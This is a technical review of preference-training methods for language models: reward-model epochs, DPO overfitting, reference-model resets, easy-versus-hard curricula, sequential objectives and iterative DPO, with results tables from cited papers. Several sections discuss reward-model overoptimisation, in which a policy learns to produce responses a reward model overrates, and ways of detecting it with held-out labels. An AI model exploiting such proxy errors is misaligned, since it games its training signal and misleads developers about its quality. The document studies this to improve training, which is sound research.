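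The team solved this by putting all the comparisons from one prompt into the same batch, so that they contributed to a single update. Accuracy on validation data improved, and training took less compute because the model processed each response only once. The team still trained for only one epoch. Further epochs quickly increased the validation loss, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. The paper does not give the size of the increase in loss.

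Annotators in that project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a different annotator would have reversed many of the labels. A model that fits every label perfectly also fits these disagreements.

A stronger warning comes from Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a 111-billion-parameter model for businesses. Cohere found that its reward models memorised their data so heavily that performance collapsed on a second epoch. It trained the reward model in two stages instead, each on different data:

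| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | about 4 million, lower quality | about 350,000, high quality |
| Source of labels | several reward models combined | strength of human preference, combined models, or fixed values |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Highest learning rate | $4\times10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ |

When the combined models disagreed with the human annotators about a sample in the better set, Cohere moved that sample to the first stage. The best data therefore came last, at a learning rate about 13 times lower.

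Both stages used soft labels. Cohere set the label to 0.999 instead of 1 for its most trusted pairs, and to 0.5 for trusted ties. A label of 1 has no finite best score gap, but a label of 0.999 has one at $\ln(0.999/0.001) \approx 6.9$ points. The softer label therefore removes the unbounded margin in the three-response example, although it wouldn't correct a label that favours the wrong response.

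The final reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better response. Cohere did not compare its recipe with training for one epoch on all the data mixed together, so it is unclear whether the score is due to the two stages, the soft labels or the quality of the data.

### Extra passes in DPO

The evidence on DPO is more mixed. *Zephyr* (2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with responses rated by GPT-4. After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked its training pairs perfectly, a clear sign of overfitting, yet three epochs produced the best model. Training for three epochs instead of one raised the score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks chat answers out of 10, from 7.00 to 7.34, and the win rate on AlpacaEval from 86.1% to 90.6%. The extra epochs helped only when supervised fine-tuning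 had lasted a single epoch. After longer fine-tuning, they made the model worse.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, reported a different result with the same dataset. The team used a form of DPO that divides each log-probability by the response's length, which is why its $\beta$ values are much larger than usual. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 55.7.

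| Learning rate | $\beta$ | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| $1\times10^{-7}$ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |

Training for three epochs instead of one, with everything else unchanged, lowered the score by almost four points and left the model worse than before DPO. But three epochs at a fifth of the learning rate still gave a small gain, and a stronger penalty prevented most of the drop. This suggests that the drop came largely from how far the policy had moved. The final Tülu 3 models trained for one epoch.

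Several smaller tests fall between these two results:

- *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several modifications of DPO, reports AlpacaEval scores of 46.4 after one epoch, 50.9 after two and 50.6 after four, with the best result at three. The researchers had tuned the other settings for three epochs, which favours that number.
- In *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024), a small model's MT-Bench score peaked at the second of five epochs in one version and at the fourth in another. In the first version, all five scores lay between 3.43 and 3.73.
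- *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) adds written explanations to the preference pairs. Over three epochs, its win rate against ordinary DPO went from 76% to 75% to 74% with general explanations, and from 74% to 71% and back to 74% with detailed ones.
- *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used DPO to train two 14-billion-parameter models to forecast events. Accuracy levelled off only at the fifth epoch for one model and the fourth for the other.

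The forecasting result may be a special case. Its preference labels came from real outcomes rather than a judge's taste, and training changed only a small set of added weights, which limits how much the model can memorise.

Training on preference data can also do harm without repetition. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes on summarisation with DPO and two related methods. With a weak KL penalty, most runs of the largest model reached their best win rate a quarter of the way through the first epoch and then got worse, before the model had seen any pair twice. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was less prone to it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey,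 describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

The same experiments help explain how Zephyr could overfit and still improve. Among models trained with DPO, accuracy at ranking preference pairs had little or no relation to summary quality. Ranking two given responses is a different task from writing a good one, so a model that ranks every training pair correctly does not necessarily write worse.

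The number of epochs alone is therefore a poor measure of risk. More epochs also mean more updates, which move the policy whether the pairs are new or repeated. To separate the effect of repetition from the effect of more updates, a study would have to compare runs of equal length on repeated pairs and on fresh pairs from the same source. None of these DPO studies does this. Until one is done, saving checkpoints during training and comparing their responses makes more sense than relying on a fixed number of epochs.

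### When the same labels choose and grade

When a developer compares checkpoints and picks the one with the highest score, that score tends to overstate how good the checkpoint is. Suppose ten policies are equally good, and each is measured with an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The errors average zero, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54, so the top-scoring policy looks, on average, about 1.54 standard errors better than it is.

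Suppose judges compare each policy with a baseline 1,000 times and every policy has a true win rate of 50%. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the policy with the highest score wins about 52.4% of its comparisons on average. A developer who reports this figure would be claiming an improvement over the baseline when there is none.

The usual solution is to split the comparisons. The developer picks a winner using 500 comparisons per policy and measures its win rate with the other 500. The measured win rate now averages 50%, which is correct, but halving the data makes the standard error $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times as large, or 2.2 points instead of 1.6.

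Setting aside half the comparisons for an unbiased measurement also makes the choice of policy worse. If the true win rates vary between policies with a standard deviation of two points, choosing with all 1,000 comparisons gives a policy 2.4 points better than the average candidate, while choosing with 500 gives one that is 2.1 points better. Losing about a third of a point is worthwhile when the decision to release a model depends on its measured win rate, but not when the developer only needs the best of the ten.

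### What held-out labels can detect

The same bias arises inside RLHF, where responses are selected by their reward model scores. If ten responses are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the top-scoring response is overrated by 1.54 points on average. This rises to 2.5 points with 100 responses and 3.2 with 1,000. Policy training searches through far more responses and learns to produce the kind that the reward model overrates.

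Suppose the developer trains one reward model on half of the labels and a second on the other half, and trains the policy against only the first. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model's score for the chosen response will be correct on average, and the gap between the two scores will show how much the first model overstates that response's score. The policy still learns from the first model's errors, because the second model is used only to detect them.

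In practice, the two models' errors are not fully independent. If judges tend to favour long answers, both halves of the data contain that bias. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the second model still overrates the best of ten responses by 0.77 points, so comparing the models reveals only half of the overrating.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of humans to label the data for a smaller proxy model. They trained a policy against the proxy, scored it with the gold model as well, and found that too much optimisation lowered the gold score. Measuring the gold score didn't prevent this decline, because the policy never trained on it. Real developers have no gold model, and a reward model fitted to a held-out half of the labels is a noisier substitute.

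Splitting the labels can even increase the errors that the policy exploits. A reward model's error falls roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so training on 30,000 labels instead of 60,000 makes the error about 1.41 times as large. Checking the reward model's accuracy on a small held-out set requires fewer labels, but that set contains responses from earlier models, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy on the unusual responses that a policy produces later.

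A developer can act on a warning by going back to the checkpoint with the highest held-out score. But that score is then too high as well, because it was used to choose the checkpoint. To get an unbiased final figure, the developer needs a third set of labels. Zhu and colleagues, for example, chose their reward model checkpoints on a validation set and reported the loss on a separate test set.

How a developer divides the data also matters, because a model can do well on the test set from memory if test prompts are nearly the same as training prompts, or if test pairs share responses with training pairs. For the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, allowed at most 200 prompts per user, and divided the data by user so that nobody's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

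Cohere used the same preference samples, including some that human annotators had rewritten, to train both Command A and its reward model. If one of those labels is wrong, the policy can learn the mistake directly, and the reward model can then reinforce it. Cohere does not report testing whether this happened. It did use human preference ratings as an outside check, continuing the last phase of training until they stopped improving.

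Splitting can also be part of training itself. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) divides the data among several DPO models; with four models, each sees a quarter of the pairs. The group then generates answers and keeps only those that pass an acceptance test. As the models trained for more epochs, the share of answers that passed fell towards zero, probably because each model had increasingly learned the peculiarities of its own quarter. A looser test based on the mean and standard deviation kept the share at about 80%, or roughly 1.2 attempts per accepted answer. Training the four models in parallel also reduced the time per epoch from 3.6 hours to 0.9. However, no single model learns from all the labels.

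### Reusing prompts with new responses

Reusing a prompt is less risky than reusing a label, because the responses and the judgement can both be new, but it still limits the variety of the data. *Tulu 3* tested this in two ways.

The first experiment added more pairs from the same prompts. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, which allows six pairs. Expanding the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 brought no overall gain, and scores fell slightly on AlpacaEval and on two tests of reading and mathematics. Adding new prompts clearly improved the results. The extra pairs repeated responses the model had already seen, as InstructGPT's shuffled comparisons did, but they did much less damage.

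Their second test compared 100,000 prompts that the model had already trained on during supervised fine-tuning with unseen prompts from the same sources. DPO with the unseen prompts gave slightly better results. This may be because the model has already settled on a way of answering the familiar prompts, which leaves less for preference training to change.

The advantage did not hold in every mixture. The team also tried adding prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to a larger set of preference data. These are the average benchmark scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

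| Prompts added to the set | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.59 |
| Unseen WildChat | 61.76 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.83 |
| UltraFeedback and familiar WildChat | 62.27 |
| UltraFeedback, familiar WildChat and unseen WildChat | 61.55 |

The unseen WildChat prompts raised the score slightly on their own. Once the set included UltraFeedback prompts, adding only the familiar WildChat prompts gave the highest score, and also adding the unseen ones lowered it. These differences were all about one point or less, and the sets also differed in size, with about 17,000 familiar WildChat prompts and 83,000 unseen ones in the final collection. The team left the unseen WildChat prompts out of the final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model but included them for the 70-billion-parameter one.

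Later studies have tended not to address the question. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the fine-tuned Tülu 3 model, removed every prompt it had already been trained on, and trained for two epochs on the remaining pairs. They did not test the filtering or the number of epochs against an alternative. On current evidence, a developer who is short of prompts has little reason to discard those used in fine-tuning, as long as the responses and labels are new.

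## Experiments that split a fixed dataset

When a developer splits an existing dataset into stages and keeps the number of passes the same, mainly the order of the data and the reference model can change. Experiments on stepwise DPO, along with others that vary only the order or only the reference model, show roughly how much each contributes.

### Stepwise DPO

The stepwise DPO of Kim and colleagues works as follows:

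1. For each source of preference data, measure the starting model's reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which it scores the preferred response higher.
2. Sort the sources from highest accuracy to lowest, so that the easiest comes first. Each source becomes one chunk.
3. Run DPO on the first chunk, with the starting model as the reference.
4. Use the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference for the next chunk, and repeat.

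The starting model's DPO reward relative to itself is zero for every response, so the first step presumably compares the model's probabilities for the two responses directly. Kim and colleagues also considered restarting every step from the original model and updating only the reference model. They rejected this because the loss began much higher and the final model would have trained on less data.

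The experiments applied the method to Upstage's SOLAR 10.7B model after supervised fine-tuning. The first chunk contained about 12,000 preference pairs from OpenOrca, and the second contained about 60,000 from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. The four benchmarks cover science questions (ARC), everyday situations (HellaSwag), academic knowledge (MMLU) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Training | Average | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
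|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.51 | 67.32 | 85.96 | 65.95 | 58.80 |
| DPO on all pairs at once | 72.67 | 69.62 | 87.16 | 66.00 | 67.90 |
| Stepwise DPO, random chunks | 72.56 | 69.20 | 87.27 | 65.96 | 67.81 |
| Stepwise DPO, easy source first | 74.31 | 71.33 | 88.08 | 65.39 | 72.45 |

Stepwise DPO scored 0.11 points below ordinary DPO when the data was split into random chunks, so splitting the data and resetting the reference model did not help on their own. Stepwise DPO did better than ordinary DPO only when the data was split by source. About 70% of that improvement came from TruthfulQA, and the MMLU score fell.

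These benchmarks measure the probability a model gives to prewritten answers, so Kim and colleagues added two tests in which the model writes its own. On MT-Bench, stepwise DPO scored 7.43 and ordinary DPO 7.35. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, the scores were 68.83 and 61.02. EQ-Bench requires answers in a fixed format, so better formatting may explain part of that gap. Kim and colleagues did not report results on either test for the random chunks.

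This experiment is weak evidence for putting easy data first. Kim and colleagues used one base model and did not report how much scores vary between runs. Because the data came from only two sources, ordering it from easy to hard also put OpenOrca first and UltraFeedback last, and these sources differ in size and content as well as difficulty. Kim and colleagues compared this order only with random chunks, not with the reverse order, which would have been an obvious check.

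### The "lower bound" explanation

Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to better reference models. Write $\gamma_\pi = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$ for how strongly a model favours the winning response. The DPO loss on one pair is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\gamma_\theta - \gamma_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

Training pushes $\gamma_\theta$ above $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so they describe $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as a lower bound. A reference that already favours the right responses sets a higher bound, and the policy should end up better aligned.

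A preliminary experiment supports this explanation. Two 7-billion-parameter models were trained on UltraFeedback with different reference models. Using a DPO-trained model as the reference instead of the starting model raised the average benchmark score from 68.87 to 70.13 in one case and from 68.41 to 69.72 in the other. In both cases, a much larger model without DPO training was a worse reference than the smaller aligned one. But the random chunks are evidence against the explanation, because their second step also had a more aligned reference and the result did not improve.

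A higher bound does not necessarily help. Under this loss, the strength of the update on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta(\gamma_\theta - \gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}))$. This factor is one half for every pair after each reset, regardless of the bound.

A reset matters more once training is under way. Yuan, Yu and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* that DPO weakens its updates as soon as the policy's margin exceeds the reference's, even if the policy still favours the losing response. Suppose $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}} = -38.6$, $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised $\gamma_\theta$ to $-20$. The factor that scales the update has fallen from 0.50 to 0.13, although the model still gives the losing response about 500 million times the probability of the winning one. Resetting the reference restores the factor to 0.50. Halving $\beta$ from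 the start would have left it at 0.28, so a weaker penalty has some of the same effect.

The figure of $-38.6$ comes from the stepwise experiment. Kim and colleagues measured the average $\gamma$ on the second dataset, UltraFeedback, at three points:

| Model | Average $\gamma$ on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | −38.60 |
| After training on OpenOrca | −25.10 |
| After training on UltraFeedback | 84.35 |

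The first rise, of 13.5, is transfer, since the model had not yet trained on any UltraFeedback pairs. The second rise is eight times as large. At $\beta = 0.1$, a typical value, it implies that the judge would choose the labelled winner more than 99.99% of the time, far more consistently than human judges do. Kim and colleagues interpret it as overfitting, and warn that a developer who downloads an aligned model to use as a reference may get one that has already memorised the same pairs. They did not measure $\gamma$ on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so it is unknown how much of the rise is memorisation.

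### Why resetting the reference weakens the penalty

With the same scores before and after, one reset has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The argument extends to any number of chunks, each with its own scores. Suppose chunk $t$ implies a score $r_t(x,y)$ for each response, and every step reaches its optimum. Each step then multiplies its reference's probabilities by $e^{r_t/\beta}$ and rescales them to sum to one. The result becomes the next reference, so the factors accumulate on the starting model $\pi_0$. After $T$ steps,

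$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(x,y) + \dots + r_T(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If every chunk implies the same score $r$, the exponent is $Tr/\beta = r/(\beta/T)$. The result is the same as one step with the penalty divided by $T$.

For example, suppose a response starts at a probability of 1% and scores 0.2 points above all the others, with $\beta = 0.1$. Each step multiplies its odds by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so its probability rises to 7%, then 36%, then 80%. A single step with $\beta = 0.033$ also raises it from 1% to 80%.

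Random chunks of one dataset should imply roughly the same score, so at the optimum, training on two of them in sequence is equivalent to halving $\beta$. Chunks from different sources imply different scores, so training on them in sequence differs from training on everything at once. In sequence, each source adds its full score regardless of how many pairs it contains. Pooled training fits a single compromise score, in which a source with 60,000 pairs counts five times as much as one with 12,000.

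*Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) proves this additive rule for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. These losses depend only on how far the policy moves from its reference on the winning response compared with the losing one, so the best movement for a chunk is the same for any reference. The movements from the chunks add up, so the order of the chunks doesn't affect the final policy.

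If every step reached its optimum, putting easy data first could not help, so the gain in the stepwise experiment must come from incomplete training, chance, or another failure of the proof's assumptions. The assumption that each chunk has a finite optimum fails for DPO on real datasets, because a pair with a single label has no finite optimum.

### Resetting the reference on undivided data

One way to separate the effect of the reference from that of the data order is to keep all the data together and update only the reference. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) does this with a "hard" update, which copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ training steps, and a "soft" update, which mixes a share $\alpha$ of the policy's weights into the reference after every step.

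They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models with $\tau = 32$ and $\alpha = 0.8$. The base version used existing UltraFeedback pairs. For the instruct version, the starting model wrote eight responses to each prompt before training began, and a ranking model picked the best and worst. Both benchmarks report how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to a baseline's:

| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO | Soft updates | Hard updates |
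|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Base | Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | 37.9 | 46.8 | 47.2 |
| Instruct | Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 |

The gains for the base model are large. For the instruct model, hard updates added 9.3 points before length adjustment but only 2.5 after it, which suggests the answers became longer. The DPO figures come from an earlier paper whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues copied, so small differences in training could also have contributed.

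The results on older Pythia models are less consistent. DPO with a moving reference won more comparisons against ordinary DPO than it lost in eight of the twelve combinations of model size (three), task (two) and kind of update (two). With soft updates, the 6.9-billion-parameter model lost to ordinary DPO on both tasks.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether resets do more than weaken the penalty. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with a range of $\beta$ values, with and without updates to the reference. They measured how far each version had moved from the original model and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 150 provocative prompts. Versions that had moved only a little scored about the same with or without updates. At greater distances, ordinary DPO's scores began to fall earlier than those of DPO with updates, which also reached a higher peak. They conclude that lowering $\beta$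 alone cannot match the effect of updating the reference.

This doesn't contradict the derivation, because real training stops well before an optimum and a reset changes the path of training. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that DPO often starts by lowering the probability of both responses in a pair. Once the policy favors the preferred response much more than the reference does, the loss is almost flat and does little to reverse that fall. Resetting the reference restores the curvature. In 100 runs of a small artificial problem, ordinary DPO moved probability onto sequences that were not in the data, and updating the reference reduced this.

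Resets therefore seem able to help, even though one reset on random chunks of SOLAR's data did not. Stepwise DPO with two chunks resets the reference only once, while the Llama experiments reset it at least every 32 steps. For the random chunks, Kim and colleagues also reported only results on prewritten answers, which might not reflect gains in chat quality. The benefit doesn't require dividing the data.

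### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Training on easy examples before hard ones is called a curriculum. Curriculum versions of DPO usually measure difficulty by the gap between the two responses' scores. *sDPO* orders whole data sources, while most other work sorts individual pairs.

Gou and Nguyen (2024), in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, split preference pairs for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model into easy and hard sets. The fine-tuned model generated two new responses to each prompt in a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, and a reward model scored and labelled them. Pairs whose scores differed by more than two points were easy, and the rest were hard. Training with DPO on the 20,000 easy pairs gave an average reward of 1.907, slightly better than the 1.859 from all 80,000. Training on the 60,000 hard pairs alone did worse than training on the easy ones.

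Their full method then continues on the hard prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the DPO model as the reference. PPO generates new responses, so this is no longer an experiment on fixed data. It does vary the order and the reference separately, however:

| Order of stages | Reference in the second stage | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
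| DPO on easy, then PPO on hard | first-stage model | 2.80 |
| PPO on hard, then DPO on easy | first-stage model | 2.32 |
| DPO on easy, then PPO on hard | fine-tuned model | 1.92 |
| PPO on hard, then DPO on easy | fine-tuned model | 1.88 |

Updating the reference mattered more than the order. With the original reference, reversing the stages lowered the score by only 0.04 points. The larger drop in the top half of the table may have little to do with difficulty, since reversing the stages also changes which algorithm runs last. The scores also come from the reward model that PPO trains against, so a policy that is freer to change can score higher without being better. Human judges preferred the full method to PPO alone on 62% of 50 helpfulness prompts and preferred PPO on 19%, but they did not compare the two orders.

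Other researchers argue that hard pairs are the most useful. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used an aligned Llama 3 model and its unaligned predecessor to compute the DPO reward gap between the two responses in each pair. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and used them to train a different model, the fine-tuned Tülu 3. These are its AlpacaEval 2 scores, adjusted for length:

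| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

The hardest 10% of pairs beat a random 10% by about one point on every dataset. The random 10% also came close to the full dataset on three of the four and beat it on Skywork, so a small subset is enough largely because the data is redundant. The results were weaker for reward models, where training on all the pairs gave higher overall accuracy on three of the four datasets. On Skywork, using only the hardest 10% reduced accuracy on reasoning questions from 83.5% to 61.4%.

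Qi and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that pairs with a small gap produce the largest updates. But they compute the gap with a different model from the one they train. The new model starts out identical to its reference, so the factor is initially one half for every pair. Small gaps may still identify informative pairs, but not for the reason they give.

The two papers also mean different things by "hard". Gou and Nguyen's labels come from the reward model, so a label is nearly random when the two scores are nearly equal. Qi and colleagues keep the dataset's original labels and rank the gaps from lowest to highest, including negative ones, so their hardest pairs are those where the aligned model's ranking contradicts the label. Some of these are probably labelling errors, while in others the judge noticed something the model failed to detect. Whether hard pairs help probably depends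 on which kind is more common in a dataset, which neither paper measures.

### What a second objective does to the first

If the chunks are meant to teach different goals, training on the second may undo some of what the model learned from the first. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They took two objectives from each of four datasets and ran DPO on one objective and then the other, in both orders. Each stage lasted one epoch, used about 1,900 to 9,000 pairs, and took the model from the previous stage as its reference. They updated only a small set of added weights.

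Their accuracy measure is the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model favours the winner more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no change overall.

| Dataset | Objective | After its own stage alone | After both, trained first | After both, trained second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmless | 67.0 | 61.4 | 59.7 |
| HH-RLHF | helpful | 66.1 | 55.4 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity | 86.1 | 80.1 | 83.9 |
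| HelpSteer2 | coherence | 66.0 | 57.0 | 59.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful | 67.3 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | instruction following | 85.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| UltraFeedback | honesty | 82.4 | 84.1 | 86.0 |

Helpfulness on HH-RLHF fell 10.7 points when harmlessness training followed helpfulness training, but each of the two UltraFeedback objectives improved after training on the other. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on how the objectives are related and how strong their signals are. In PKU-SafeRLHF, many harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, and later helpfulness training did not weaken that preference.

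The last two columns suggest that "forgetting" is a misleading word for much of the loss in accuracy. An objective's final accuracy differed by no more than four points whether it was trained first or second, and in two cases it was slightly higher when the objective was trained first. Helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 67% to below 60% in either order. Most of the loss comes from combining two conflicting objectives, and would occur even if the objective that loses accuracy were trained last.

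The additive rule predicts this, and it can be tested against the study's figures, which include the average reward margin. This margin is $\beta$ times how much more the trained model favours the winner than the original model did. If movements add, an objective's margin after both stages should equal the sum of its margins after each stage alone.

| Objective | Own stage alone | Other stage alone | Sum | Measured, trained first | Measured, trained second |
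|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (HH-RLHF) | 0.93 | −0.36 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Helpful (HH-RLHF) | 0.73 | −0.51 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Verbosity | 4.05 | −0.36 | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| Coherence | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| Harmless (PKU) | 14.07 | 1.32 | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
| Helpful (PKU) | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Instruction following | 8.20 | 6.15 | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
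| Honesty | 5.33 | 7.47 | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

All sixteen measured margins are within 30% of the sum, and nine are within about 10%. The fit is surprisingly good, given that each stage lasted only one epoch and the rule assumes an exact optimum. A developer could therefore estimate how badly two objectives will interfere by training on each one separately and measuring how that training affects the other.

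Average margins can hide losses, though. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness margin doubled after harmlessness training while accuracy fell by ten points, because large gains on some pairs outweighed small losses on many others. In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness pairs with the largest margins after the first stage lost the most in the second. Sorting pairs by their first-stage margins would be expected to cause some of this loss, since unusually high values tend to be followed by lower ones. In UltraFeedback, however, the pairs with the largest first-stage margins gained the most.

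Bhandari and colleagues also looked for a direct conflict between objectives, in which an update that improves the second would worsen the first. The two sets of updates were almost perpendicular in every run, at angles between 88° and 90.4°, and they suggest that indirect drift is a more likely cause. The evidence is weak, as they acknowledge, because directions in a space of 84 million weights are usually close to perpendicular, and even a slight opposition can add up over hundreds of steps.

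The study has no model trained on both objectives at once, so it shows what happens when objectives conflict but not whether mixing the pairs would have produced a better compromise than training in sequence.

### Sequences compared with pooled training

Tamine and colleagues compared training in stages with training all at once, though only on a model with 135 million parameters. They split UltraFeedback into nine parts by prompt source and trained with IPO on three, six or all nine, either one after another with a reset each time or all together. On 512 held-out pairs, they measured how far two models differed in their preference for the winning response. Retraining with a different random seed gave a baseline.

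| Sources | Difference between sequence and pool | Difference between seeds | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 2.2% |
| 9 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 3.0% |

Choosing between a sequence and a pool mattered only slightly more than the random seed, although the gap widened with the number of sources. The difference should be larger under the exact solution, where the sequence adds up nine full scores. Training probably stopped long before reaching that solution, because each source had at most three epochs and the team kept the checkpoint that did best on validation pairs from the current source.

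Tamine and colleagues tested three orders of the sources on four models, the largest of which was Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the order never made more than twice as much difference as changing the seed. They got a similar result when they repeated the test with DPO on the two smallest models. These results make the 1.75-point advantage of easy-first over random chunks on SOLAR look unusual. Both findings could be right, because the UltraFeedback sources share a judge and a set of response writers, whereas OpenOrca is a separate dataset. Tamine and colleagues also measured preferences between existing responses, so they could have missed a change in the quality of newly written answers.

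The main purpose was to measure how much each source contributes. A standard measure, the Shapley value, averages what a source adds to every combination of the others. Nine sources make 511 combinations to train on, but if the changes in score from different sources add up, it is enough to train nine models, one per source. The score that a model trained on any combination would give a response can then be reconstructed from the nine separate changes. The reconstructed preferences differed from those of models trained in sequence by no more than twice the difference between random seeds.

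For each prompt, the team then used the reconstructed scores to pick one of 16 existing responses, and three reward models rated the choices. With a 500-million-parameter Qwen model, most of the sources derived from FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks, contributed little. ShareGPT and UltraChat, two sets of chat conversations, differed clearly from the other sources under one of the three reward models. The method cannot generate text from a reconstructed combination, so a developer would still have to train on the chosen sources to see what the model writes.

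## Experiments that refresh responses without new human labels

In the experiments below, unlike those on fixed datasets, the policy generates new responses during training, and a reward model or an answer checker evaluates them.

### Iterative DPO step by step

Iterative DPO repeats ordinary DPO on fresh responses. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published an early open recipe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

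1. Fine-tune the base model on example answers.
2. Train a reward model for one epoch on a mixture of public preference datasets, then leave it unchanged.
3. Take 20,000 new prompts. The current policy writes 16 responses to each, half of them with a setting that makes its word choices more predictable.
4. Score every response, and pair the best with the worst. Discard the pair if the two are identical.
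5. Run DPO for two epochs on all the pairs so far, starting from the latest policy and keeping the fine-tuned model as the reference.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until three rounds have used 60,000 prompts, then pick the best policy on a validation set.

Pairing the best response with the worst gives a clear contrast. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 16 responses differ by about 3.5 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 for two random responses. By the end of the third round, however, the policy has trained on the first round's pairs six times and on the third round's pairs twice. Dong and colleagues report that continuing from the latest policy, rather than restarting from the fine-tuned model each round, halved the training time with no loss in performance.

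| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Iterative DPO, penalty for long responses | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| Iterative DPO, different reward model | 20.7 | 24.3 |

Part of the gain over offline DPO may come from the reward model rather than the rounds. The reward model was trained on a wide mixture of chat, safety, mathematics and code data, so its scores reflected many more human judgements than a single preference dataset contains. The last row supports this explanation. When Dong and colleagues used UltraRM-13B, an older reward model with a stronger preference for long responses, iterative DPO scored below offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and only slightly above it on Arena-Hard.

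### How often to refresh the responses

Lanchantin and colleagues kept the scoring method fixed and varied how many training steps they ran before switching to the latest policy to generate responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on mathematics, where a program checked each answer, and on chat prompts, where an existing reward model scored the responses.

| Steps between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge |
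|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
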